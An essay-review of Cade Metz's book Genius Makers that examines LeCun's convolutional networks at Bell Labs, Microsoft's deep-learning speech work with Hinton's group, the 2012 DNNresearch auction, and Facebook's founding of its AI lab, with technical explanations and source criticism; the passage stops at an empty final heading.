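# Genius Makers on Yann LeCun, Facebook AI Research and Microsoft's missed chances

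## The book, and LeCun's convolutional networks before 2012

Cade Metz's *Genius Makers* is a history of neural networks, computer programs that learn from examples, and of the people who took them from a few university laboratories into Google, Facebook, Microsoft and other large companies. Metz reports on technology for *The New York Times*. Dutton published the book in March 2021 and advertised it as the product of hundreds of interviews. Thirty of its 371 pages are notes on sources. Interviews are good for scenes and motives but less reliable on who believed what in 1988, particularly when the people interviewed have since won the argument. Three of the researchers in the story, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

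The prologue is set in December 2012, when Hinton and two students auctioned their company, DNNresearch. Chapter 1 then goes back to 1958. Of the 21 chapters, four matter most for LeCun and Microsoft. Chapter 3, "Rejection", covers LeCun's early career and the years when few people wanted neural networks. Chapter 4, "Breakthrough", includes Microsoft's work on speech with Hinton's group at the University of Toronto. Chapter 7, "Rivalry", includes Mark Zuckerberg's recruitment of LeCun for Facebook. Chapter 12, "Dreamland", follows the Microsoft executive Qi Lu, who tried to turn the company towards deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. A *Library Journal* reviewer called competition the book's recurring theme, though there was little competition for people like LeCun during roughly the first twenty-five years of his career.

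### Neural networks, and why they went out of fashion

A neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (its bias), and puts the sum through a curve that flattens out at both ends. With inputs $a_1, \dots, a_n$, weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$, bias $b$ and curve $f$, its output is

$$x = f\Big(b + \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j a_j\Big)$$

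That output then becomes an input to other units. A programmer decides which units connect to which, and training on examples sets the weights.

Metz starts with the Perceptron of Frank Rosenblatt, a Cornell psychologist. In July 1958 Rosenblatt fed cards into an IBM computer, some with a mark on the left and some on the right, and after about fifty cards the program could nearly always tell them apart. Two years later he had a purpose-built machine, the Mark I, which looked at printed letters through 400 photocells. Metz explains its learning roughly like this: if a spot was black more often than white on cards showing an A, the machine gave that spot a high weight. This is too simple. A count of that kind would also reward spots that are black in every letter, and those are no help in telling an A from a B. Rosenblatt's rule changed the weights when the machine gave a wrong answer, in the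 direction that would have made the answer better. (Elsewhere in the chapter Metz does describe the Perceptron as learning from its mistakes, which is the right idea.)

A single layer of weights acting directly on an image cannot do much. Suppose the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two spots is black. Each spot alone must then push the sum over the threshold, so both together push it over by even more, and the network answers "yes" when it should answer "no". Marvin Minsky, who went to school with Rosenblatt and became one of the founders of artificial intelligence, doubted that such networks could do more than simple tasks. By the early 1970s, according to Metz, researchers had almost abandoned the idea.

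More layers remove the limitation, at the price of a new problem. When the final answer is wrong, which of the thousands of weights further back should change, and by how much? Backpropagation is the method that works this out. Training begins with a measure of error $E$, typically the squared gap between the outputs and the desired outputs, and changes each weight $w$ by a small step against its effect on the error:

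$$w \leftarrow w - \varepsilon\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial w}$$

The derivative is the rate at which the error changes as that weight increases, and $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the step. For a weight feeding an output unit, the derivative is easy to compute because the unit's output can be compared directly with the desired output. A deeper unit has no desired output, so the algorithm takes the error signals of all the units it feeds, multiplies each by the weight of the connection, adds the results and multiplies the total by the slope of the unit's own curve. One pass from output back to input gives the derivative for every weight in the network.

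*Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) traces this idea to control theory in the early 1960s and credits the psychologist David Rumelhart and others with popularizing it in the 1980s. But Hinton told *Communications of the ACM* that people were "very suspicious of the idea you could just learn from the data". The suspicion was reasonable because big networks needed more examples than most researchers had, training was slow, and no one could guarantee that training by small downhill steps would not get stuck in a poor solution. In practice it rarely did, and LeCun and colleagues still called this something of a theoretical mystery in 1998. Rival methods such as the support vector machine, which looks for the widest gap between two classes of examples, had tidier mathematics and a training problem with a single best answer.

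The usual statement that most researchers had given up on neural networks by 2000 is fair for academic machine learning but much less fair for industry. In the same 1998 paper, LeCun and colleagues described backpropagation as probably the most widely used learning algorithm of any kind and reported that a large share of commercial character readers relied on it. They were not neutral, but their account suggests that the method was still in wide use.

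### From Paris to Bell Labs

LeCun came to backpropagation by his own route, as a student in Paris. On a web page from the early 2000s, he recounts that he proposed a version of it in his pre-doctoral work of 1983–84, when he had no theory to justify it, and published it in French in 1985. His version sent "virtual targets" backwards through the network instead of derivatives, giving each inner unit a value that it should have produced. He describes a special form of this algorithm as equivalent to backpropagation. By this account, he was one of several people who arrived at the method at around the same time.

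LeCun also read Hinton's work, including one paper that, he told *Communications of the ACM*, used coded language to get around the taboo about neural nets. He decided he had to meet Hinton. After finishing his doctorate in 1987, he joined Hinton's group in Toronto as a research associate. There he completed SN, a program for building and training networks that he had begun with his friend Léon Bottou, and strengthened the theory of backpropagation. In 1988 he moved to AT&T Bell Laboratories in New Jersey.

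Bell Labs already had people working on handwriting. *Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits* (Denker, Gardner and colleagues, 1988) described a reader for zip code digits that combined classical and neural techniques. Five of its nine authors later wrote the 1989 papers with LeCun. In the earlier system people had chosen the first few layers of connections by hand, but with LeCun the group let training set all of them.

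### How a convolutional network works

A 16-by-16 image of a digit has 256 pixels. If each of 768 units in a network's first layer were connected to every pixel, each unit would have 256 weights and a bias, and the layer would have 197,376 numbers to learn. The Bell Labs group had 7,291 handwritten digits for training. A network with so many adjustable numbers can fit its training examples in many ways, most of which fail on new digits. Full connection also ignores the arrangement of the pixels. Such a network would learn just as well if the pixels of every image were scrambled in the same way, because nothing in its design marks two pixels as neighbours.

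A convolutional network connects each unit to only a small patch of the image, such as 5 pixels by 5. The 25 weights on the patch form a filter. If the filter has positive weights along a diagonal and negative weights on either side, the unit responds strongly to a diagonal stroke and weakly to a blank patch.

Since a stroke that helps to identify a digit in one part of the image will probably help in another, the network applies the same filter everywhere. All the units with the same filter share one set of weights, and their outputs, laid out in a grid, make a feature map: a coarse picture of where that kind of stroke occurs. Other filters produce other maps. For the unit in row $r$ and column $c$ of map $m$, counting rows and columns from zero, the formula for a single unit becomes

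$$x_{m,r,c} = A\tanh\Big(S\Big[b_{m,r,c} + \sum_{i=1}^{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} w_{m,i,j}\;p_{2r+i,\,2c+j}\Big]\Big)$$

Here $p$ denotes the image's pixels, with a border of background added. The curve is a hyperbolic tangent, which keeps the output between $-A$ and $A$, and its steepness depends on $S$. Weight sharing means only that the weights $w$ do not depend on $r$ or $c$. In training, backpropagation adds up the derivatives from every position where the filter was applied and then updates the filter once.

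The 2s in the formula subsample the image. Neighbouring units take input from patches two pixels apart, so the map has half the resolution of the image in each direction. A stroke's presence and rough location matter, but its exact position varies between writers and can mislead. If the whole digit moves two pixels to the right, the pattern in the map moves one place to the right. Later layers apply filters to these maps, so they respond to combinations of strokes.

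*Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a network of this design. Its first hidden layer has 12 maps of 8 by 8 units, or 768 units in all. Each unit has 25 inputs and a bias, so there are 768 × 26 = 19,968 connections. But the units in a map share their 25 weights, so the layer has only 300 weights. The 768 biases, which are not shared, bring the total to 1,068 free parameters, about a nineteenth of the number of connections and less than a hundredth of what full connection would need. The same counts of connections and parameters appear in a patent application that AT&T filed in January 1990, *Hierarchical constrained automatic learning network for character recognition* (Denker, Howard and colleagues).

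The second layer also has 12 maps, of 4 by 4 units, and each unit takes input from 5 by 5 patches in eight of the first layer's 12 maps. This layer has 38,592 connections and 2,592 free parameters. The third layer has 30 units, each connected to every unit in the second layer, and the output layer has 10 units, one for each digit. The whole network has 64,660 connections and 9,760 free parameters. More than half of those parameters, 5,790, belong to the 30 units in the third layer, which don't share weights.

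The digits came from envelopes that passed through the Buffalo, New York, post office. LeCun and colleagues trained the network on 7,291 of them and tested it on another 2,007. After 23 passes through the training set, which took three days on a Sun workstation, the network got 10 of the training digits wrong (0.14%) and 102 of the test digits (5.0%). The gap shows that even this heavily restricted network had partly memorised its examples. But the restrictions clearly helped. LeCun had earlier compared five designs on simple digit images, and the one with two levels of feature maps did best. He judged that a two-layer, fully connected design had too many degrees of freedom.

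The same seven people wrote a second paper that is easy to confuse with this one. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989) moved the subsampling into separate layers, which average small blocks of each map, and cut the free parameters to 2,578. They reported 3.4% errors, down from 5.0%, but their test set also contained 700 printed digits, on which the network made no mistakes. The error rate on handwritten digits alone was about 4.6%. A more useful figure for a post office was that the system got only 1% of the handwritten digits wrong if it could refuse the hardest 9%. Le Cun and colleagues admitted that they had tuned the refusal rule on the test set, so the real figure was probably a little worse. About half of the errors came from faulty separation of one digit from the next, a step that Postal Service contractors had carried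 out before the images reached the network.

### Whose idea was it?

LeCun's papers credit earlier researchers for parts of his networks' design, though Guinness World Records gives his team the record in *First neural network to identify handwritten characters* and Metz's subtitle uses the word "mavericks". The Japanese researcher Kunihiko Fukushima had already built the neocognitron, a network that alternated layers of local filters, repeated across the image, with layers of lower resolution. He took this arrangement from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on simple and complex cells in the visual system. LeCun and colleagues cite a 1982 paper on the neocognitron and say the main difference is that it learned without being told the right answers, while their network used backpropagation from labelled digits. Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams had described weight sharing in 1986,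 and LeCun and colleagues trace local connections back to the perceptron.

The Bell Labs group contributed the combination, trained from pixels to answer on real mail, with an error rate that anyone could compare with other methods. This was a substantial achievement, but a different one from inventing the architecture, and a history built around a few strong personalities tends to confuse the two. Even the Guinness title is generous, since Denker's 1988 system read zip-code digits with partly neural methods before LeCun's did.

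### Reading cheques, and the break-up of AT&T

The 1998 paper describes LeNet-5, the mature version of the network, which has seven layers and takes a 32 by 32 image as input. The first layer has six feature maps of 28 by 28 units, and the second averages 2 by 2 blocks of them. Sixteen smaller maps and another averaging layer follow, and the remaining layers classify the character. In LeNet-5, the units of a map share their bias as well as their filter, so the first layer needs only 6 × 26 = 156 parameters for 122,304 connections. The whole network has 345,308 connections and 60,000 parameters. LeCun and colleagues compared methods on a standard set of handwritten digits and found that convolutional networks beat all the others.

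Reading a cheque takes more than recognising digits, because people write amounts with the digits running together. The system proposed many places where it might cut the handwriting, had LeNet-5 score each resulting piece, and then chose the sequence of pieces with the best overall score. LeCun and colleagues stored the alternatives as a graph and found a way of passing derivatives through it. They could then train the parts together to get the whole string right, and nobody had to label thousands of badly cut characters by hand. (Is the right half of a cut-up 4 a 1, or not a character at all? They raised the question themselves.)

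NCR, a maker of banking equipment that AT&T then owned, built the system into its cheque readers. LeCun and colleagues give conflicting figures for how much it read: several million cheques a day in their abstract, but millions a month, in several banks across the United States, in their introduction. They revised the manuscript between November 1997 and April 1998, so perhaps one figure is older than the other. Either way, banks were trusting a convolutional network with a great deal of money more than a decade before large internet companies took an interest.

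By the time the 1998 paper came out, LeCun had largely moved on from handwriting recognition. At the end of 1995 AT&T decided to split off NCR and its equipment business, Lucent, and LeCun became head of image processing research in the new AT&T Labs. He writes on his web page that he felt handwriting recognition had reached a point of diminishing returns, particularly now that NCR, the main outlet for the research, was leaving. He had also come to think that handwriting was an inefficient way to communicate with a computer, except in a few special situations. From 1996 to 2001 he spent much of his time on DjVu, a format that reduces a scanned colour page to 30 to 100 kilobytes by compressing the text separately from the background. Bottou and Patrick Haffner, two of his co-authors on the paper, also worked on DjVu.

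Metz heads chapter 3 with the quotation "I was definitely thinking I was right the whole time." As a statement about the method, it fits what LeCun did before and afterwards. The web page, which dates from before his success, gives a less heroic picture of those years. Nobody had refuted convolutional networks, and a bank was a satisfied customer. But the work lost its route into products, and LeCun sensibly found a problem whose solution his new employer could use. "Rejection" describes the attitude of other academics better than what happened inside AT&T.

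By 2004 LeCun was a professor at New York University and had returned to convolutional networks, with uses including real-time face detection. LeCun (2010) describes a typical network as one to three stages of filters, nonlinear functions and pooling (the later name for combining neighbouring values in a map), followed by a classifier. This design was very similar to the Bell Labs group's work in 1989. In 2012 Hinton and two students in Toronto trained a much larger network of the same family on GPUs, graphics chips that also do this arithmetic quickly, and by December they had formed a company and put it up for auction.

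## Microsoft's speech recognition work with Hinton's group, and the 2012 auction

Microsoft was among the bidders, and by then its researchers had worked with Hinton for about three years. They had used neural networks to cut errors in transcribing telephone conversations by about a third, and had published the method. Metz covers this work in chapter 4 of his book, whose main character is Hinton. Li Deng, a speech scientist at Microsoft Research in Redmond, recounts it in *Deep Learning from Speech Analysis/Recognition to Language/Multimodal Processing* (2014) from the perspective of people who already worked on speech, with Hinton entering midway through.

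Neural networks were an old idea in speech recognition too. Hinton had co-written a 1989 paper on recognising speech sounds with a "time-delay" network. Deng (2015), in *Deep Learning for Speech/Language Processing*, classes this as a one-dimensional convolutional network, with filters that slide along time instead of across an image. In 1990 Nelson Morgan and Hervé Bourlard joined a neural network to the standard kind of recogniser. Deng published his own work on neural networks in 1994, but he had no GPUs, training was very slow, and he never made the network big or deep.

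Deng went on to build models of how people produce speech, in which the vocal tract moves towards a target for each sound but usually starts the next sound before reaching it. The models did very well when another program had already narrowed the possibilities to about a thousand candidate transcriptions. Working out a whole sentence from scratch took far too much computing, and Deng says Microsoft could not ship them.

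Deng describes what followed after "Geoff Hinton came along" in 2009 as three "kluges", an engineer's word for inelegant fixes. First, the new recogniser ignored the real dynamics of speech and processed a longer stretch of sound at a time. Second, it worked backwards from sound to label, whereas Deng's models had worked forwards from label to sound. Third, because nobody knew how to train such a deep network directly, the researchers started it off with a method that Hinton's group had published in 2006. The kluges beat the principled approach that Deng had spent years on, though five years later he still listed all three as limitations.

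The timing also depended on hardware. Nvidia released CUDA, its library for general computing on GPUs, in 2008. According to DiMarco (2023), switching to GPUs made machine learning at the University of Toronto about 30 times faster than on the multiprocessor machines of the day. DiMarco credits Hinton's student George Dahl with the group's first big result on GPUs, in speech, in 2009. Another student, Abdel-rahman Mohamed, worked on speech with Dahl and later wrote with the Microsoft researchers too. Deng counts GPU programming among the skills behind Microsoft's large systems of 2010.

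In December 2009 Deng, his colleague Dong Yu and Hinton ran a workshop on deep learning for speech at NIPS, the main neural network conference. Deng summarised it as an imaginary first meeting between the two fields. In his dialogue, deep learning boasts that it can recognise phonemes, the individual sounds of speech. Speech recognition calls this a nice first step and asks it to recognise noisy sentences from unknown people.

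### How a neural acoustic model works

A speech recogniser cuts a recording into short overlapping slices, typically a hundred per second, and turns each into a list of numbers describing its energy at different frequencies. It then looks for the words that best explain the slices.

The standard tool was the hidden Markov model. This treats speech as a sequence of states that nobody can observe directly, where a state is roughly one part of a speech sound, such as the start of a *t*. From one slice to the next the model either stays in its state or moves to another, with fixed probabilities, and each state tends to produce certain kinds of sound. For slices $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and states $s_1, \dots, s_T$,

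$$p(x, s) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(s_t \mid s_{t-1})\; p(x_t \mid s_t)$$

where the first factor at $t=1$ is just the probability of starting in that state. The recogniser looks for the word sequence with the highest total score, after also taking into account how likely those words are in the language.

The second factor, the probability that a state would produce this particular slice, comes from the acoustic model. From the 1980s this was nearly always a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of bell-shaped clouds:

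$$p(x \mid s) = \sum_{k} c_{s,k}\; \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_{s,k}, \Sigma_{s,k})$$

A slice scores well for a state if it falls near the centre of one of that state's clouds. One of Microsoft's systems had about 9,000 states with 40 clouds each, or about 360,000 clouds in all. Each cloud covers only a small region, so what the system learns about one sound does little to help it recognise others. A neural network, by contrast, uses the same hidden units for every state.

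But a neural network answers the opposite question. Given a slice and its neighbours, it estimates how probable each state is, $P(s \mid x)$, and the hidden Markov model needs $p(x \mid s)$. Bayes' rule connects them:

$$p(x \mid s) = \frac{P(s \mid x)\, p(x)}{P(s)}$$

For any given slice $p(x)$ is the same whichever state is under consideration, so it cannot affect which one wins, and the recogniser can drop it. That leaves the network's estimate divided by how common the state is in the training data. Suppose silence fills 25% of the training slices and some rare sound fills 1%. If the network gives silence a probability of 50% and the rare sound 10%, silence looks five times as likely. After the division silence scores 2 and the rare sound scores 10. (This may look perverse, but the rest of the recogniser already allows for how often each sound and word occurs, and without the division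 it would count that twice.)

All of this was available in 1990, but networks with many layers were hard to train. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal at each layer by the slope of the activation function. For the usual S-shaped curve with output $h$, that slope is $h(1-h)$, which is at most a quarter. After five layers, the slopes alone can shrink the signal by a factor of 1,024. The weights may shrink it further or make it much larger.

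The 2006 method gets round this by training the layers one at a time, without labels. Two neighbouring layers, with activities $v$ below and $h$ above, form a restricted Boltzmann machine. It gives every combination of activities an energy,

$$E(v,h) = -b^{\top}v - c^{\top}h - v^{\top}Wh$$

and a probability proportional to $e^{-E}$. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and the biases $b$ and $c$ so that the patterns found in real speech become more probable. The upper layer's activities then serve as the data for the next pair of layers. Once the stack is complete, backpropagation adjusts all of it on labelled speech. In an abstract for a talk at Microsoft, Hinton, in *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings*, argues that this solves two problems together, the shortage of labelled examples and the difficulty of finding good weights.

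Deng also calls it a complicated process and lists easier remedies, such as choosing the random starting weights more carefully, using more training data, or replacing the S-shaped curve with one that is flat on only one side. The technique most closely tied to Hinton's name therefore soon had simpler substitutes, but large deep networks remained in use.

Microsoft's most important contribution was to change the network's outputs. Speakers pronounce a *t* differently depending on the sounds around it, and industrial recognisers had separate states for the different contexts. Earlier neural networks had used context only as extra input. In 2010 the Microsoft researchers and Dahl gave the network an output for each context-dependent state, which raised the number of outputs from 100 or 200 to between 1,000 and 30,000. Deng is candid that the original motive was to keep using Microsoft's decoder,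 the software that searches for the best word sequence. The company had invested heavily in it, and a network with the same outputs as the old acoustic model could work with it directly. The design also turned out to be much more accurate. Microsoft's wish to keep its old software thus led directly to the better recogniser, which is hard to fit into a story of visionaries against a slow-moving company.

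The collaborators also found that deep networks did better when trained on something closer to the raw spectrum of each slice than on the compact, hand-designed summary of it that most recognisers had used since 1982.

### Three experiments

The first test was TIMIT, a small collection of American English sentences read aloud, in which experts have marked every speech sound. Dahl and Mohamed worked on it in Toronto. The second, by Dahl, Yu, Deng and Alex Acero, used spoken queries to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. In the third, Frank Seide and Gang Li of Microsoft's Beijing laboratory worked with Yu on Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations. Switchboard results are measured by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. The error rate for TIMIT is calculated the same way but with speech sounds instead of words, and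 for Bing it is the share of queries with any mistake.

Deng gives these results, with the relative reduction worked out here from his figures:

| Test | Training speech | Gaussian mixtures | Deep network | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT (sounds) | 3 hours | 24.8% | 23.0% | 7% |
| Bing voice search (whole queries) | 24–48 hours | 36.2% | 30.1% | 17% |
| Switchboard (words) | 309 hours | 23.6% | 15.8% | 33% |
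| Switchboard (words) | 2,000 hours | 21.7% | 14.6% | 33% |

These figures come from a tutorial given two or three years after the Bing and Switchboard papers, so some may include later tuning. The gain on TIMIT was small, but the older system already included Deng's own elaborate speech model. The networks for TIMIT and Bing had five layers of 2,048 units. The Switchboard network had seven, with about 25 million weights between the hidden layers alone, some 400 times the total number of parameters in LeNet-5, LeCun's cheque reader. The 309 hours of speech come to roughly 110 million slices, which gave a network of this size enough to learn from.

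The two Switchboard rows show the neural network's advantage most clearly. The Gaussian system improved by only 1.9 percentage points when it was given more than six times as much speech and many more Gaussian components. Switching to a neural network trained on the original 309 hours improved results by 7.8 points.

Still, the one-third figure somewhat overstates the new method's advantage. Deng's tutorial includes results from Tara Sainath and IBM's Brian Kingsbury, who also trained on about 300 hours of Switchboard. Their Gaussian system, with more refined training, had an error rate of 14.5%, which is better than Microsoft's first neural network if the test calls were comparable. Their own deep network reached 12.2%, a reduction of 16%, while a convolutional one reached 11.8% and a combination of the two 10.4%. Both companies improved on their old systems, but the size of the improvement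 depended a good deal on how much work had gone into the old system. Microsoft Research therefore seems a little boastful in claiming, on a 2013 slide, that the research community had made no progress for more than ten years before Microsoft cut the error from about 23% to under 15%.

### Was Microsoft slow?

On 25 October 2012 Rick Rashid, the head of Microsoft Research, gave a talk in Tianjin, China, while software transcribed his English and translated it into spoken Mandarin. Microsoft Research put the recognition error for this demonstration at under 7%. Rashid gave a higher error rate for the new technology on Microsoft's website. He wrote that it got about one word in seven or eight wrong, compared with one in four or five for earlier systems, and that it was "still far from perfect". The two figures probably describe different things. One man speaking into a good microphone is much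 easier to transcribe than strangers chatting on the telephone, and Rashid's figure is close to the Switchboard result for telephone conversations.

A month later in *The New York Times*, Markoff (2012) credited the new techniques and faster computers with rapid improvements in speech recognition, computer vision and drug discovery. In an interview excerpted by his department in UW CSE's *Wired* (2013), Ed Lazowska, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, called the Tianjin demonstration "one of many things made possible by Hinton's work". That is true, though Deng, Yu and Seide also deserved credit.

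Google moved at about the same time. In September 2013 *MIT Technology Review*, in a passage that Deng reproduces, said Google and Microsoft had both used deep learning to impressive effect over the previous year, with Facebook following them. Google had sharply reduced the errors in its voice recognition services with technology from its 2012 experiment on recognising cats in video stills. By June 2014 its engineers were using recurrent networks, which carry information forward through time, for voice search and dictation in 50 languages. Google moved fast once it started, but the Switchboard paper had come out in 2011 and the Bing paper in January 2012, and a survey of the method in November 2012 had authors from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM. The record shows that up to the end of 2012 several companies shared a method with one university group, and Microsoft was ahead for much of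 that time.

A better example of a missed chance is Research in Motion, the Canadian maker of the BlackBerry. Hinton offered the company the improved speech recogniser for free, through an intern, and it replied that it wasn't interested in speech recognition. TeamDay's *Hinton & Jeff Dean* summarises the conversation in which Hinton told this story to Google's Jeff Dean, who commented that BlackBerry had a keyboard.

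### The auction at Lake Tahoe

The bidding started because of the Toronto group's work on images rather than speech. A large convolutional network built by Hinton's students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever had won ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in photographs. *GQ*, introducing an extract from *Genius Makers*, says that people had considered neural networks a dead end until this work proved otherwise. That is wrong for speech, as Microsoft Research already knew. DiMarco more carefully says that the speech result came first, but that people did not fully appreciate how general the method was until ImageNet.

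In the extract, Metz writes that the Chinese internet company Baidu offered Hinton $12 million for the rights to his work. Hinton wondered whether he could get a better offer and, on a Toronto lawyer's advice, set up DNNresearch with his two students. He later told Dean that he formed a company because buyers had separate budgets for acquisitions and salaries, and the acquisitions budget was about ten times bigger.

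Four companies bid: Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, a two-year-old London start-up. Hinton ran the auction by email from room 731 of Harrah's, a casino hotel at Lake Tahoe, during the December 2012 NIPS conference. Because of his bad back, he typed standing up, with his laptop on an upturned rubbish bin on a table. He did not tell the bidders who the others were. After each bid, the others had an hour to raise the price by at least $1 million.

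The bids came to Hinton's Gmail account, and Microsoft complained beforehand that Google could read them. Google's terms of service ruled this out, but nobody outside Google would have known if it had broken them. Hinton and Microsoft both accepted the risk. "We were fairly confident Google wouldn't read our Gmail," Hinton told Metz.

DeepMind, which could offer only its own shares, dropped out early. Microsoft left as the price climbed towards $20 million, but later rejoined. At about $22 million Hinton suspended the auction to talk to one of the bidders, and half an hour later Microsoft left for good. The timing suggests that Microsoft was that bidder, but Metz doesn't name it. Baidu and Google carried on. A Baidu executive in Beijing took over the company's bidding at $24 million, and Hinton cut the bidding window to 30 minutes. Near midnight, at $44 million, he paused the auction to sleep.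 The next day he told everyone that the auction was over and that he was selling to Google. The people at Google thought he was joking, since the price was still going up.

Hinton later admitted that he had wanted this result all along. Kai Yu, the researcher who had begun Baidu's approach to Hinton, had guessed that Hinton would choose Google or at least another American company, because Hinton's back would keep him from travelling to China. So the $44 million price is a poor measure of what the company would have fetched, and it's far from certain that Microsoft could have won by bidding more. The University of Toronto's announcement of the sale, *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013), mentions that Google had recently given Hinton's group $600,000. Under the deal, Hinton could stay in Toronto for much of the year and divide his time between the university and Google,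 which would also support his graduate students there.

When Microsoft dropped out of the bidding at $22 million, it kept its speech technology, along with Deng, Yu, Seide and the engineering that made large networks work in a real recogniser. It also stayed in touch with Hinton. In May 2013, two months after the university announced the sale, he and Deng ran a conference session on speech with Kingsbury, with Google now listed beside Toronto as Hinton's affiliation. DNNresearch's ideas were already public, and in *Episode 72* of the podcast unSILOed, the host asked Metz why such a company was still valuable.

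Microsoft's main loss in the auction was probably the people. It was strong in speech, but Krizhevsky and Sutskever had just produced the best image recogniser in the world, and both went to Google. A published paper describes a network's design but leaves out much of the judgement needed to train the next one. Hinton's presence was valuable too, though it did not settle every argument inside Google. In the spring of 2014, according to an account of the book in 3M Health Information Systems' *AI Talk*, Google's deep learning researchers asked for 40,000 GPUs and managers balked at first. Google eventually spent $130 million on them, about three times the price of DNNresearch and nearly six times the bid at which Microsoft had dropped out.

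## Zuckerberg's recruitment of LeCun, and the competition for researchers

When Hinton joined Google, Facebook had no deep learning researcher of comparable standing. The Conversation's *Are you an expert in machine learning* pointed out in December 2013 that Facebook already used simpler machine learning to place adverts, rank posts and suggest friends. A few Facebook engineers were also trying out convolutional networks. In 2013, Mark Zuckerberg, his chief technology officer Mike Schroepfer and other managers discussed what the company would need over the next ten or twenty years. According to Popular Science's *Inside Facebook’s artificial intelligence lab*, Zuckerberg first hired Marc'Aurelio Ranzato from Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, and then approached LeCun.

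### How LeCun came to accept

LeCun gave his own account soon afterwards in an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science, which he had founded. Facebook wanted advice on getting into deep learning, so it called him and Yoshua Bengio. It then put LeCun in touch with Schroepfer and asked whether he would like to join. He said he was happy at NYU, didn't want to leave New York, and was doing work he couldn't do in industry, such as robotics and computational neuroscience. Facebook asked him to suggest other people, and he did. Zuckerberg then called him about creating a research lab, and LeCun repeated that he wouldn't leave NYU or New York. After LeCun visited California and talked to Zuckerberg in person, they agreed that he could stay in New York and keep his university post part-time.

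These concessions were easy for Facebook to make, because its New York office was just up the street from the university. LeCun stepped down as director of the Center but kept his students, his postdocs and his teaching. He had run a department at AT&T, and he liked the idea of building a laboratory from scratch.

Metz tells the story more as a pursuit. He titles chapter 7 "Hello, this is Mark, from Facebook", which is how Zuckerberg introduced himself on the phone to Clément Farabet, a former student of LeCun's. According to Shortform's *PDF Summary* of the book, Facebook set up the laboratory in reaction to Google, and Zuckerberg wanted to lead the field, while Schroepfer cared more about concrete results. LeCun mentions Google several times in the NYU interview, but never as the reason for the laboratory. He emphasizes his own reluctance, as one might expect from a professor explaining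 a second job to his university. By 2015 he was telling Popular Science that Zuckerberg had offered him "carte blanche" to build the best AI laboratory in the world, and he no longer mentioned his refusals.

The accounts differ mainly in emphasis. In the week of LeCun's appointment, The Conversation already described the rivalry that Metz later wrote about, calling the appointment Zuckerberg's response to Google's purchase of DNNresearch.

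### What Facebook set up

*Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab* (2013), an AFP report of 9 December, said that LeCun would start in January. Facebook also hired his NYU colleague Rob Fergus. It planned teams in New York, London and at its headquarters in Menlo Park, California. LeCun said that New York had plenty of people with experience of industrial research, and that some Europeans would move there but not to California. Details of the London laboratory were vague from the start. By 2015 FAIR's third site was a small office in Paris, where about five people worked with INRIA, the French institute for computer science. New York and Menlo Park had about 20 people each. FAIR had roughly 30 research scientists and 15 engineers in all, a small number for a company with 1.5 billion users.

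LeCun told Popular Science that to attract the best people, a laboratory needs ambitious long-term goals, some freedom for its researchers and a very open attitude to publishing. Openness helps because a scientist's reputation depends on work that others can read and build on. Someone who spends five years on secret projects has little to show a university or the next employer, so a secretive company has to pay more. FAIR published nearly everything it did, released much of its code and worked with people at Twitter and Google's DeepMind on Torch, a shared software library for training neural networks.

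Personal ties mattered too. Léon Bottou, LeCun's friend since the 1980s, left Microsoft Research for FAIR in March 2015, and Kaiming He later made the same move. Vladimir Vapnik, a colleague from Bell Labs, became a consultant in November 2014, although he had co-invented the support vector machine, which had helped push neural networks out of fashion.

FAIR was supposed to do research and leave products to others. A separate group, Language Technology, ran the translation service that 330 million people used. But FAIR's research was never far from products. LeCun boasted that a working idea could reach 1.5 billion people within a month, and the team behind M, Facebook's experimental assistant, expected to try out whatever FAIR had ready to test. Such an arrangement depends on the chief executive's willingness to wait for results, which no contract could guarantee.

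### Zuckerberg at Lake Tahoe

Zuckerberg went to the NIPS conference that December, a year after Hinton had held his auction there. He hosted a small reception for leading researchers the night before the public announcement. Drawing on social media reports, Braun (2013) writes in *Mark Zuckerberg NIPS* that Zuckerberg attended a Facebook party where the company announced LeCun's job, and that he was on a panel at the deep learning workshop.

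Zuckerberg's workshop session was a half-hour of questions and answers. There were guards at the door, and the audience was so large that a neighbouring workshop stopped to make room for the overflow. Alex Rubinsteyn and a co-author complained in a blog post, *NIPS and the Zuckerberg Visit* (2013), that Zuckerberg had earned his place on stage with money instead of research, and said they had never been to an academic conference with so much talk of getting rich. Organisers replied in the comments that they had learned of the visit only a day or two before the conference, that the workshop had invited him, and that he had directly affected only two of the 35 workshops.

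Max Welling, one of the two conference chairs, gave the most useful reply. He found the visit exciting, and was glad that companies gave students good jobs and paid for grants and conference meals. But Zuckerberg had announced that Facebook had built the best face recognition system ever in under three months, and Welling wondered whether outsiders would get the network, the algorithm or the data to check this. LeCun had not yet started work at Facebook. If the system was DeepFace, as seems likely, Facebook's best-known early success in deep learning did not depend on hiring him, though it did use a convolutional network. According to the 2014 DeepFace paper, which Ranzato co-wrote, DeepFace was trained on four million facial images of more than 4,000 people, and few universities had a comparable dataset.

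LeCun's new job also drew him into a dispute about whether AI was dangerous. On 19 November 2014 Zuckerberg hosted Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, for dinner in Palo Alto. Musk feared that machines cleverer than people could turn against them, and LeCun, another Facebook researcher and two executives tried and failed to change his mind. Pulse Nigeria's *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the feud over killer robots* reprints a 2018 newspaper report of the dinner, but Metz wrote that report too, so it does not independently confirm the book's account.

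### What a researcher cost

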